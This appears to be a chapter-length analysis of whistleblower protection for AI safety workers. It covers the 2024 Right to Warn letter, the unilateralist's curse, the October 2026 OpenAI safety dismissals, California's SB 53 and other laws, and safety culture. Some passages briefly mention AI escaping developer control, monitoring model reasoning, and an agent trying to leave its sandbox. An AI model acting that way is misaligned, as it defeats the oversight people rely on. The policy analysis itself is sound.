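An employee who catches a factory dumping poison in a river can usually point to a law against it. An evaluator who finds that an AI model is dangerous may not be able to, because legislators have not decided how often a model may succeed at hacking into a hospital's network. The lack of a law weakens her case with outsiders and can leave her without legal protection where the law covers only reports of lawbreaking.

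Her evidence is also probabilistic. Nine successes in 20 attempts give a 95% confidence interval of about 23% to 68% for the true success rate. A copy of a network has no staff watching for intruders, so the rate against a real network could be lower. Even if she knew the exact rate, she would not know whether any criminal will try. If she warns people and no attack comes, she will look like an alarmist even if the risk was real.

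Companies treat much of this evidence as a trade secret. In *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Katyal argued that secrecy around proprietary algorithms was one of the main obstacles to holding their owners accountable, and that protecting whistleblowers could help overcome it. One of her examples is Christopher Wylie, who risked liability for breaking his non-disclosure agreements when he revealed that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested about 50 million Facebook profiles. US federal inquiries followed his disclosure.

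Wylie could describe what his firm had done without teaching anyone how to attack a hospital, but the evaluator's logs of nine successful break-ins may show readers how to carry out another. If she published her conclusion without the method, outsiders could not check it. She needs a recipient who can examine everything in confidence and has the technical skill to understand it.

### The Right to Warn letter

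In June 2024 a group of AI researchers called for whistleblower protections in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Of the thirteen signatories, eleven were current or former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind, VentureBeat reported. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing concerns outside their companies, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. They argued that, without effective government oversight of these companies, employees were among the few people who could hold them to account.

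The signatories asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and not to punish critics by withholding equity they had already earned. They wanted an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise. They also asked companies to let staff discuss risks in public, as long as staff protect trade secrets, and not to retaliate against anyone who publishes confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. They accepted that people should try an adequate anonymous process first, where one exists, a position close to De George's.

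The signatories gave few details about what had alarmed them, which was the main complaint in Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. *The Open Letter*, a response from CASMI, a research centre at Northwestern University, similarly objected that the former employees were worried about "a piece of paper they signed" instead of warning people about the technology. This criticism seems unfair to people whose complaint was that such agreements stopped them from giving details. But outsiders could not tell whether the signatories were holding back something alarming or had little to reveal.

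The companies have met some of these demands. OpenAI had already dropped the exit agreement that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the signatories, had refused to sign. In October 2024 it published a policy on raising concerns, including a hotline that accepts anonymous reports. California now requires large frontier developers to offer an anonymous internal channel. A company-run hotline still falls well short of what the signatories wanted, because it does not send reports to an independent expert body. Some employees have become more willing to criticise in public, as Anthropic staff did when they backed Jacob Coxon's warning in September 2026.

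No leading developer appears to have promised to tolerate the publication of confidential information. A company that made this promise would have to accept leaks whose contents it could not foresee, and each employee would decide for themselves whether the other processes had failed. That could produce too many leaks even if every employee were honest and careful.

### Ten people with the same information

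*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, a 2016 paper by the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, describes a problem that arises when any member of a group can act alone. In one example, scientists accidentally create a form of HIV that spreads through the air, and each must decide whether to publish the discovery. They all want to do good, but they make different errors in estimating the effects of publication. Any one of them can publish, so the decision falls to whoever has the most favourable estimate, and that person is likely to have overestimated the benefits. The more people who can act alone, the larger the most extreme error is likely to be. Auctions have a similar problem, known as the winner's curse, because the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

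Suppose ten insiders see a worrying test result that is in fact harmless. Each has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to disclose it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one discloses it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A company could therefore have frequent mistaken leaks even if everyone there is careful.

If the danger is real and each of ten insiders independently has only a 30% chance of speaking about it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. The group is therefore a very good safeguard even though each member is unreliable. Anyone who uses the unilateralist's curse to argue for silencing insiders has to count this benefit too.

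Requiring some agreement among the insiders gives a better balance. The table assumes that people who privately favour disclosure can find one another, and that they disclose only if there are enough of them.

| Insiders who must favour disclosure | Chance of disclosure when there is no danger | Chance of disclosure when the danger is real |
|---|---|---|
| One | 40% | 97% |
| Two | 9% | 85% |
| Three | 1% | 62% |

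Requiring two people to agree before disclosing a danger, instead of leaving the decision to one, cuts mistaken disclosures by more than three-quarters, and most real dangers still come out. If only one scare in ten is real, a disclosure that needs one person will be right about 21% of the time, compared with about 52% for one that needs two. An evaluator considering going public therefore has a strong reason to consult a trusted colleague first, if she can do so safely.

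All these figures assume that the ten insiders decide independently, which is unlikely in practice. If the same faulty test misled all ten in the same way, they would all speak or all keep quiet, and the chance of a mistaken disclosure would be 5%. If they all responded the same way to an intimidating manager, the chance that anyone revealed a real danger would be 30% instead of 97%. Real groups fall somewhere between full independence and acting identically.

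Bostrom and his colleagues suggest that people in this position talk to one another, defer to the group's view, or consider what the others' inaction implies. The last of these can greatly change a person's confidence. Suppose the evaluator is 90% sure that the danger is real, then learns that nine colleagues saw the same results and said nothing. All nine would keep quiet about 4% of the time if the danger were real (0.7⁹), and about 63% of the time if it were not (0.95⁹), so her confidence should fall to about 37%.

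But this works only if silence is evidence of what people think, and the Amsterdam experiment suggests people speak up less often than they expect to. If the evaluator's colleagues would keep quiet whether or not the danger was real, because they are afraid or expect a launch bonus, their silence should not change her mind. She would learn much more by asking them privately what they think.

The curse is also much less serious when a mistake is easy to correct. An insider who posts attack instructions online cannot take them back, whereas a mistaken warning given in confidence to a competent regulator wastes only a few days of some people's work. It makes sense to let a single worried employee contact such a regulator, and to expect considerably more agreement before anyone publishes technical details.

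### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the evaluator OpenAI had asked to audit the Hugging Face incident (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Balesni had also worked on the investigation, and Wang was a programme manager.

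OpenAI said the three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, but did not specify which ones. A spokesperson described a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), which relays reporting by TechCrunch and CNBC. In an internal memo, a research leader praised their work and told staff that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns.

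Constantin later wrote that OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), the company suspected them of leaking model designs, and the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room. OpenAI had good reason to be strict about security, because it had just given a model its first Critical rating for hacking and a security team cannot check messages that have disappeared.

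The researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied on 8 October in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. They deny leaking information about OpenAI's model designs to The Information, a technology publication, and say they do not believe their dealings with outsiders went beyond the mandates of their jobs. They say that internal policies for the Hugging Face investigation "were being developed in real time" and that Korbak made every effort to follow them. Balesni was working on agreements between companies to keep advanced models monitorable, so that people can still follow a model's reasoning well enough to spot trouble. The three researchers say he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.

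Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, but not in writing, that it was firing him over how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company's reason for firing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff had not removed it when she asked. She said that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she told the executive within minutes. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three researchers for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

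It is hard to know who is right. The researchers have an interest in clearing their names, and OpenAI has the evidence but has not published it. Both sides could be partly right, since someone can do useful safety work in good faith and still break a rule about messaging apps. An independent investigator with access to the messages could probably settle most of the dispute. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concluded more broadly that AI companies alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

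### Safety work or disclosure

The House Democrats called the three "apparent whistleblowers", but the researchers mostly describe themselves as employees doing their jobs. This case is awkward for all three philosophical theories, because they assume that an insider knows when she is stepping outside her normal work. Korbak had to tell METR about an incident inside OpenAI that his employer had asked METR to investigate. The conversation could be a routine briefing if OpenAI had authorised its contents, or an unauthorised disclosure if it had not.

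That line depends on rules, so people need to know the rules before they talk. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with external safety organisations. Useful rules would specify what staff may share with an evaluator, which recorded channel they should use, and who must quickly answer questions about doubtful cases. They would also protect the company, because it could show exactly what an employee had done wrong. If the rules are vague, a careful employee may decide it is safest to tell the evaluators as little as possible.

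The researchers say that the dismissals have already made former colleagues afraid to speak, though outsiders can't easily measure this. If fear reduced each of ten insiders' chances of revealing a real danger from 30% to 10%, the chance that at least one spoke would fall from 97% to 65%, and the chance that at least two did would fall from 85% to 26%. Fear therefore has a greater effect on disclosure by at least two insiders, which is the kind that best avoids the unilateralist's curse. The real effect could be worse, because a well-publicised dismissal can frighten everyone at once.

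On 29 October the House Democrats asked OpenAI to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They also asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They wanted to know whether the company had fired anyone else for raising concerns or talking to safety groups, and gave OpenAI until 13 November to answer.

On 16 November OpenAI announced that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would assess its safety work from inside the company. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* cover discussions with employees and dispute resolution. The fired researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, but that has not happened. An assessor entitled to question staff could learn about an omitted test without anyone having to leak it.

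How much the assessors learn will depend on their access. Sam Altman had promised outside researchers the same access as employees, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's pledge. If the assessors are not allowed to see the evaluator's longer test runs, the hospitals will still depend on her to mention those runs.

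## Legal protection for whistleblowers

The law can make it safer for an engineer to report safety problems. A protected disclosure is a report for which the law forbids the employer to retaliate, for example by firing, demoting or threatening the person who made it. But no law protects every honest warning, and an engineer who misjudges the law's conditions can lose her job and have no claim against the company.

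### What a whistleblower law has to settle

A whistleblower law has to define who may report, what they may report, and who may receive the report, such as a supervisor or a regulator. It also has to specify how sure the worker must be of the facts, what each side must prove in court, and what the worker receives if she wins.

A gap in any of these six parts can make the others worthless. Generous damages don't help a contractor if the law covers only employees. An employee may lose her protection by telling a journalist what she could safely have told a regulator. If she tells the right person but must then prove why her manager fired her, she will struggle because the company holds the manager's emails. If she wins three years later, she may have already had to sell her house. If each part of a law is adequate for 90% of the workers who deserve protection, independently of the others, all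 six are adequate for only 0.9⁶ of them, or about 53%.

For AI, the largest gap has been in which reports the law protects. Sayidali and colleagues explain that the US has no single federal whistleblower law. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of dangers to the public, but only by government employees, and most states protect private-sector workers only if they report a violation of the law. An employee who reports that a model can break into hospital computer systems may therefore be unprotected, because the model may not violate any law.

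### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Under the text published by FindLaw, a frontier developer may not retaliate against a "covered employee" for reporting that it has broken the Act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk. It also may not use a contract to prevent such a report. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe what she reports. She may report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate.

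SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of "critical safety incidents", such as a loss of control over a model that injures someone. It is unclear how many people that includes. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis from a legal think tank, suggests that courts could interpret this to include everyone who works on information security, or only part of the safety team. California's older whistleblower law still protects other employees who report illegal conduct, including violations of SB 53. Neither law covers contractors, although developers often hire them to test models.

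The definition of catastrophic risk is narrower than the term suggests. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

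The evaluator who found that a model could break into a hospital's network is probably a covered employee under SB 53. But she fears that criminals will use the model, and LawAI points out that an attack directed by a human is not the kind of danger the law covers, however many people it harms. She would do better to report that the company broke SB 53, which forbids large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. If the framework promised to report the strongest test result, leaving out the longer runs may be a violation. If it made no such promise, she may have nothing to report that SB 53 covers.

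SB 53 makes retaliation much easier to prove. An employee has to show only that her report was probably a contributing factor in the company's action against her. The company must then show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action for legitimate reasons without the report. A court can order temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider whether retaliation would deter her colleagues from speaking up. The order stays in force during an appeal. If she wins, the court may order the company to pay her lawyers' fees.

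The state can fine a company at most $10,000 per violation for retaliating against a whistleblower. SB 53 defines a large frontier developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million, so each fine is at most 0.002% of such a company's revenue, equivalent to a $2 fine for someone who earns $100,000 a year. A lawsuit by the employee is a more serious threat, but the employee has to be willing to sue.

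Large developers must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. They must give the reporting employee monthly updates and share reports and responses each quarter with officers and directors, except those accused of wrongdoing. LawAI noticed that an employee may use the channel if she acts in good faith, but is protected from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause for her belief. An employee with an honest hunch could therefore use the channel properly, have her identity leak, and have no claim under SB 53 if the company retaliates.

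### The late amendments

Earlier drafts of SB 53 protected more people. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the official analysis for an 11 September hearing, lists changes meant to address opponents' concerns. Legislators removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, dropped independent audits due to begin in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty for other violations from $10 million to $1 million. According to San Francisco Public Press, the whistleblower definition changed between 2 and 5 September, and the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, later said he could not recall the details. An expert panel convened by the governor had recommended covering contractors and third parties.

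Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower version to the newspaper. He said that if too many people had protection, more of them might use it unfairly, and that developers had a legitimate interest in their trade secrets. His concern about secrets is less convincing because SB 53 protects reports to officials and colleagues, but not to the press, and exempts whistleblower reports to the Attorney General from the state's public records law. Giving contractors the same protection would not have given them any right to publish.

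Another critic thought even the final version went too far. *More on SB 53*, a post in the newsletter Out of Control, warns of serious side effects and notes that California already had significant protections for whistleblowers. It traces the popularity of such clauses in AI laws to the founding myths of the major companies, whose staff have always thought their work could be catastrophic. That explanation may be right, but the older protections cover only illegal conduct, so they would not help someone who reports a lawful danger.

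Under SB 53, a covered employee may report a catastrophic danger before anyone gets hurt. San Francisco Public Press also reported that the law mostly protects people only after harm has occurred, but this seems to be a misreading. Most of the critical safety incidents in FindLaw's text do involve actual harm, but the whistleblower rules use them mainly to identify whose job qualifies. The employee doesn't have to prove that more than 50 people will die. She does need reasonable cause to believe that the danger is that large, and few engineers could say confidently whether an attack would injure 40 people or 60.

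### New York and the European Union

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier models, in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The state relies on its existing labour law to protect whistleblowers. That law covers employees and independent contractors who report what they reasonably believe is a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. According to LawAI, a significant danger to even one person can be enough. Before going to a public body, workers must usually make a good-faith effort to tell their employer, as the evaluator has done.

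She would therefore be better off in New York than in California, where most frontier developers have their headquarters. But she can't choose which state's law applies to her, and a researcher employed in San Francisco will generally have to rely on California's.

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 covers many more people, including contractors, shareholders, trainees and job applicants. It also protects colleagues and relatives who might suffer because of a report. LawAI considers the lack of similar protection for relatives a weakness of SB 53, since couples in the Bay Area often both work in AI. Under the Directive, a worker needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true, and may report directly to a public authority. If she shows that she made a report and then suffered harm at work, the employer must prove that it acted on justified grounds unrelated to the report.

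The Directive also protects people who go public if they reported to an authority and it took no appropriate action within the time limit, usually three months, or if they reasonably believe that the public is in imminent danger. The rule resembles Richard De George's advice to try other routes first, but adds a deadline and an exception for emergencies.

The Directive covers only breaches of EU law, which leaves out some dangers. The AI Act extended it to breaches of the Act itself, and that protection is due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the most capable models, opened an online channel where people can report anonymously and exchange messages with officials. A researcher in San Francisco can send the office a tip, but European employment protections are unlikely to help her much if she loses her job.

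### Bills in Congress

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties. The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report violations of federal law, security flaws that might let someone steal an advanced system, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger. It would cover security warnings like Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo to OpenAI's board about spies.

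The worker could complain to the Secretary of Labor, and could take the case to a jury in federal court if the Secretary did not issue a final decision within 180 days. If she won, she would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. The employer could not use a contract to make her give up these rights or force her into private arbitration first.

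*The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) urges Congress to pass the bill but recommends extending it to outside evaluators. A researcher at an evaluator such as METR may see a developer misreport test results, but the developer is not her employer and may not be paying for her work. The paper also recommends protecting people who refuse an order they reasonably believe is illegal, which would cover some conscientious objectors.

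Their analysis also shows that the value of double back pay depends on whether it includes lost equity, which US courts have not settled. Anthropic engineers report median total pay of about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. If a court excluded equity, double back pay would come to about $557,000 for each lost year, no more than an engineer would have earned anyway. Existing law also lets employers stop sponsoring a worker's visa, and the bill does not clearly forbid this as retaliation. Gitau and colleagues propose letting a worker whose visa is at risk stay for up to two years, with renewals while her complaint is pending.

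They object most strongly to the words "failure to appropriately respond", which they say would require whistleblowers to show both that a danger existed and that the company responded inadequately. This objection is a little overstated, since the bill protects anyone who reasonably believes that a violation has occurred, even if she is wrong. But a tester who knows a great deal about a danger may know very little about what executives are doing about it. The company could point to a meeting she never heard about and argue that her belief was unreasonable.

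PolicySoup's tracking page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, lists the bill as still in a Senate committee. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from the same month, would forbid retaliation against AI whistleblowers and also has a section on independent audits. Three more ambitious AI bills were before Congress in early December. None of them would override stronger state laws, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), so the protections in California and New York would probably survive if one passed.

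| | California's SB 53 | New York's labour law | EU Directive and AI Act | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status, December 2026 | In force | In force; RAISE Act due in January 2027 | AI Act breaches included from August 2026 | Bill in Senate committee |
| Covers contractors | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Covers lawful dangers | Catastrophic risks only, for covered employees | Yes, if substantial and specific | Generally no | Yes, if the response was inadequate |
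| Covers going to the press | No | No | Under certain conditions | No |

### A firing that nobody outside can judge

In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her raising concerns about child safety and objecting to the planned launch of "adult mode", which would allow sexual content in ChatGPT. According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI said that her departure was unrelated to those concerns and that she had discriminated against a male employee. She flatly denies the discrimination allegation.

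At least three explanations are possible from the outside. OpenAI may have received a genuine complaint and acted on it as it would have for any employee. It may have used a baseless complaint as a pretext. Or the complaint may have had some substance, but managers fired her when they would have only warned a more agreeable colleague. The last explanation is especially hard to prove, because every document about the complaint could be accurate. A court would need to know when the complaint arrived, who decided to pursue it and what OpenAI did in similar cases, and most of that evidence is inside the company.

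The rules of proof could therefore decide such a case. Suppose a judge is convinced that an executive's warning played some part in her firing, but thinks there is a 60% chance that the company would have fired her anyway. If she had to prove that she would otherwise have kept her job, she would lose. Under SB 53's rules she would win, because 60% is well short of clear and convincing evidence. But in 100 such cases, about 60 companies would lose even though they would have fired the person anyway. That may be reasonable as a way to encourage warnings, but it is harsh on an employer that was protecting another employee from discrimination.

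The OpenAI executive would have trouble getting that far under SB 53, because sexual content that reaches children, though a serious danger, isn't a catastrophic risk as California defines it. The state's older law could help her if she had reasonable cause to believe that the launch would break a law and had reported this to the right person.

Timing might make up for some of the missing evidence. Gitau and colleagues propose that courts presume retaliation whenever an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report, unless the employer proves otherwise. California already has a similar rule for some claims. The presumption would help an engineer who raises one alarm in ten years and loses her job the next month. It makes less sense for a tester whose job is to raise alarms. If she makes a protected report every two months, she is always within 90 days of one, so any dismissal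 would be presumed retaliatory. In her case, a court would learn more by comparing her treatment with that of testers who reported no problems.

### Thirty past whistleblowers

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines what makes people report wrongdoing. Beri and Baker picked 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one from Wikipedia and the other compiled by the Government Accountability Project, a US organisation that supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries, and about three-quarters are American. For each case, Beri and Baker recorded up to 58 facts from interviews, news reports and academic work, and gave a range where some information was missing.

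The typical whistleblower was a well-educated man in his forties at an organisation with over 10,000 employees. At least 90% were insiders, mostly mid-level staff or executives. Fraud was the most common kind of wrongdoing, followed by safety violations, and in 80% of cases the wrongdoing was still going on. At least two-thirds first reported it within a year of finding out. Half first reported it inside their organisation, but at least 83% eventually reported it outside.

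At least 87% of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied seem to have had moral reasons. At least a third also held a grudge, and 27% had a financial motive. Beri and Baker also recorded possible deterrents, including fear of retaliation in at least 43% of cases, doubt that anyone would act in at least 40%, and social pressure in at least 47%.

Whistleblowers' fears were often justified: between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation, including harassment and unjust dismissal, and four received death threats. Whistleblowing damaged the careers of 43% to 57%, but helped 17% to 30%. Erin Brockovich, who was not an insider, received $2.5 million after helping to expose a gas and electricity company and now campaigns for clean water.

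Everyone in the sample was well known and had reported wrongdoing successfully, so the study can't show what distinguishes them from people who said nothing, who may have cared just as much about right and wrong. The sample may exaggerate how common retaliation is, because some of these people may have become famous through dramatic retaliation. It could also understate it, because it leaves out anyone whose manager frightened them into dropping the matter. Even if the 30 were a random sample of all whistleblowers, 17 known cases of retaliation would be compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 39% and 73%.

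Only 13% of the whistleblowers sought anonymity. Beri and Baker attribute this largely to having sampled famous people. They also suspect that stress affected people's judgement. In an earlier study of 26 whistleblowers in the drug industry, half had stress-related health problems.

Beri and Baker make ten recommendations for a government office that would receive reports about AI. They would give whistleblowers a large share of any fine and set fines high enough to make breaking the law unprofitable. They would forbid retaliation and offer witness protection to people who face violent threats. The office would accept anonymous reports and protect its computers well enough to keep identities secret. It would need plenty of staff and money to process reports, since it would attract few good ones if it ignored them. They also recommend publicity, visible signs that the office is effective,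 and an advice service to help people work out whether they have reasonable cause to report.

The advice service seems particularly useful for AI. An evaluator often doesn't know whether what she has seen is a violation, and she may currently have to ask her employer's lawyers.

### Rewards and their limits

The 30 cases provide little direct evidence for rewards, because only four people used procedures that could have paid them. Beri and Baker rely more on other research. They cite Wallmeier's 2023 review of experiments, which found that rewards make people more likely to report wrongdoing. The review also found conflicting evidence on whether money weakens people's moral reasons for reporting.

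There is also some evidence from outside the laboratory. In 2010 the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales published a study of 216 alleged corporate frauds in the US. Employees had exposed 41% of the cases in healthcare, where people who report fraud against the government can often claim a share of the money recovered, but only 14% in other industries. Healthcare differs from other industries in other ways, so the rewards may not explain the whole gap. Protection from financial loss seems to matter as well. Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos found that employees filed more workplace safety complaints after US states increased unemployment benefits, which made losing a job less costly.

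The best-known reward programme belongs to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the money collected in a successful case if the sanctions exceed $1 million. Beri and Baker credit the programme with more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023. Philip Berger and Heemin Lee found that accounting fraud became less likely at companies that the programme newly exposed to whistleblowers. This decline is a better sign of success than penalties, because a programme that deters fraud has fewer penalties to collect.

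The SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 fiscal year and gave awards to 47 people. These figures don't give a success rate, because cases take years and two people sent more than 14,000 of the tips. The volume of tips shows how much sorting an AI office might have to do. False tips would be especially expensive to check if each required an expert to rerun tests on a frontier model.

AI companies also pay so well that a modest reward may not tempt anyone. Suppose a researcher would lose an amount *L* by reporting, her report has a probability *p* of leading to a fine, and she would receive a share *r* of it. For her to break even on average, the fine has to be at least

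*L* / (*p* × *r*)

If a whistleblower stands to lose $2 million, about what Daniel Kokotajlo risked, and has a 10% chance of receiving 20% of a fine, the fine must be at least $100 million for the expected reward to cover the loss. SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, so a single violation would not qualify for a reward under the SEC's rules, which require sanctions of more than $1 million. People with strong moral reasons may report despite the loss, as many in the 30 cases did, but those reports depend on individual conscience rather than on the reward.

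A more basic difficulty is that a reward paid as a share of a fine depends on someone having broken a law. Such rewards could work well against a company that lies to a regulator or breaks a binding safety rule. An engineer who warns about a lawful but reckless release would get nothing unless the government paid for useful warnings from its own budget.

### Company policies

Companies can promise protection without waiting for legislation. OpenAI's policy on raising concerns covers legal and company rules generally. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 was more specific about AI, promising staff an anonymous way to report breaches of the policy itself and saying that non-disparagement agreements would not stop them from raising safety concerns publicly. Google's code of conduct forbids retaliation against people who report possible violations, but it is a general code that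 was not written for people testing frontier models.

Anthropic's promise about public criticism addresses the problem that Kokotajlo faced at OpenAI. SB 53 makes reports that a large developer violated its own published safety framework matter more, because such a violation now breaks California law. But none of these policies sends a disputed report to an independent body that could overrule the company. Managers investigate, decide whether the employee acted properly and choose what to disclose. The three researchers whom OpenAI fired in October 2026 disagree with the company about what its rules required, and no neutral party has ruled on the dispute.

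The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that worked on the analysis by Gitau and colleagues, campaigns for developers to publish their full whistleblowing policies. Researchers could then compare employers before accepting a job. Publication would be more useful if companies also reported how many concerns they received and how many led to a change, since employees may not trust a reporting channel even when the policy is well written.

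### Whether protection is an institutional solution

Legal protection is institutional in one sense, because it applies to whoever holds the job. It reduces the self-control someone needs to report bad news, and it can also affect people who never report anything. A manager who knows that any of ten testers could safely go to the Attorney General has a reason to include the longer runs from the start.

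Sceptics can reply that the system still begins with one person taking a risk. The law forbids retaliation but can't prevent it, and the remedy may arrive years later. It also can't make former friends answer her calls or another company hire her. In the 30 cases, social pressure deterred people at least as often as fear of retaliation did. Even with a right to sue OpenAI or Google, the evaluator may not feel safe, because she could face a very long fight.

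Forbidding retaliation also costs governments much less than hiring inspectors who understand frontier models, and companies may find it easier to accept than audits. SB 53 gives some support to this suspicion, since legislators removed the audits but kept a narrower set of whistleblower protections. LawAI points out that companies need not tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, so disclosure falls to certain employees. Gitau and colleagues even present protection for public disclosure as an alternative to more regulation, arguing that companies could innovate freely while insiders warned the public if risks arose. Anyone who accepts Henry Shue's account of the duty to protect should be uncomfortable with that proposal, since outsiders would again depend on an engineer's willingness to speak.

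Inspectors need insiders' help because a company can withhold bad results from auditors. The SEC has both investigators and whistleblowers, and each makes the other more useful. This is a good argument for protecting whistleblowers alongside inspection, but it doesn't justify replacing inspection with whistleblower protection. Beri and Baker warn that companies might cite a very generous whistleblower programme as a reason to resist audits.

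In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations urged the Senate to adopt binding safety standards and mandatory independent audits as a minimum, and listed whistleblower protections among the other measures that deserved attention (ARI, 2026). Putting standards and audits first makes sense because an official who receives a warning needs a standard to apply and the power to enforce it. Currently, California's Attorney General could agree with all of the evaluator's report about the hospitals and still have no clear authority to delay the launch unless the company had broken a law.

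## Safety culture inside AI companies

People who discover a danger at work usually tell their employer before they tell an official. Three-quarters of recipients of whistleblower awards from the US Securities and Exchange Commission had first tried to address the problem internally, according to *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal for developers to publish their whistleblowing policies. How colleagues and managers respond to concerns therefore matters a great deal.

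Safety culture is the set of shared habits and expectations that determine how an organisation treats warnings, mistakes and delay. The term spread after the Chernobyl nuclear disaster of 1986, when advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency used it in their report on the accident. Organisations with the same formal rules can have different safety cultures. For example, two AI companies might both let any tester stop a training run. At one, testers do so every few weeks and their colleagues barely notice. At the other, nobody has tried since the last tester to stop a run spent a month justifying it.

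Culture also differs from individual virtue in that a company doesn't lose it when one brave engineer changes jobs. Where engineers routinely stop training runs over safety concerns, even a timid newcomer will probably learn to do the same. In that respect culture works like an institutional arrangement, except that nobody can establish it by signing a document.

### Habits that make up a safety culture

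A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't, such as when an AI agent tries to leave its sandbox and fails only because a password has expired. Near misses are much more common than accidents, and an organisation can learn from them before anyone gets hurt. But the person who knows most about a near miss is often the one who caused it, and they may not report it if they fear punishment. The psychologist James Reason therefore recommended a "just culture", in which managers forgive honest mistakes but still punish recklessness. They would not punish an engineer who set up a sandbox wrongly and reported it, but they would punish one who switched it off to save time.

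Psychological safety is a team's shared belief that its members can admit a mistake, ask a naive question or contradict the boss without suffering for it. Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations at Harvard, came to the idea through a study of nursing teams at two hospitals, published in 1996. She expected the better-led teams to make fewer drug errors, but they had higher recorded error rates, apparently because their nurses were more willing to talk about errors. If one ward makes 20 errors and reports 90% of them, while another makes 40 and reports 25%, the safer ward will have 18 recorded errors and the more dangerous one only 10.

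A team can be pleasant to work in without being psychologically safe, as with the friendly bosses whom Widder and colleagues heard about.

Halting work also has to be routine. On Toyota's assembly lines, a worker who spots a defect pulls a cord to call a team leader, and the line stops if the two of them cannot fix the problem in time. Researchers who studied US aircraft carriers describe a sailor who reported losing a tool on deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. Commanders diverted the planes already in the air to bases on land while the crew searched, and later commended the sailor at a ceremony.

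OpenAI's 30-minute rule is a step in this direction, but it depends on an alarm from monitoring software. A fuller version would let any engineer trigger it. The company could also count how often staff do so, since a year of frontier training without a halt would be a worrying sign. Such a halt is temporary and does not settle who has formal authority over a release.

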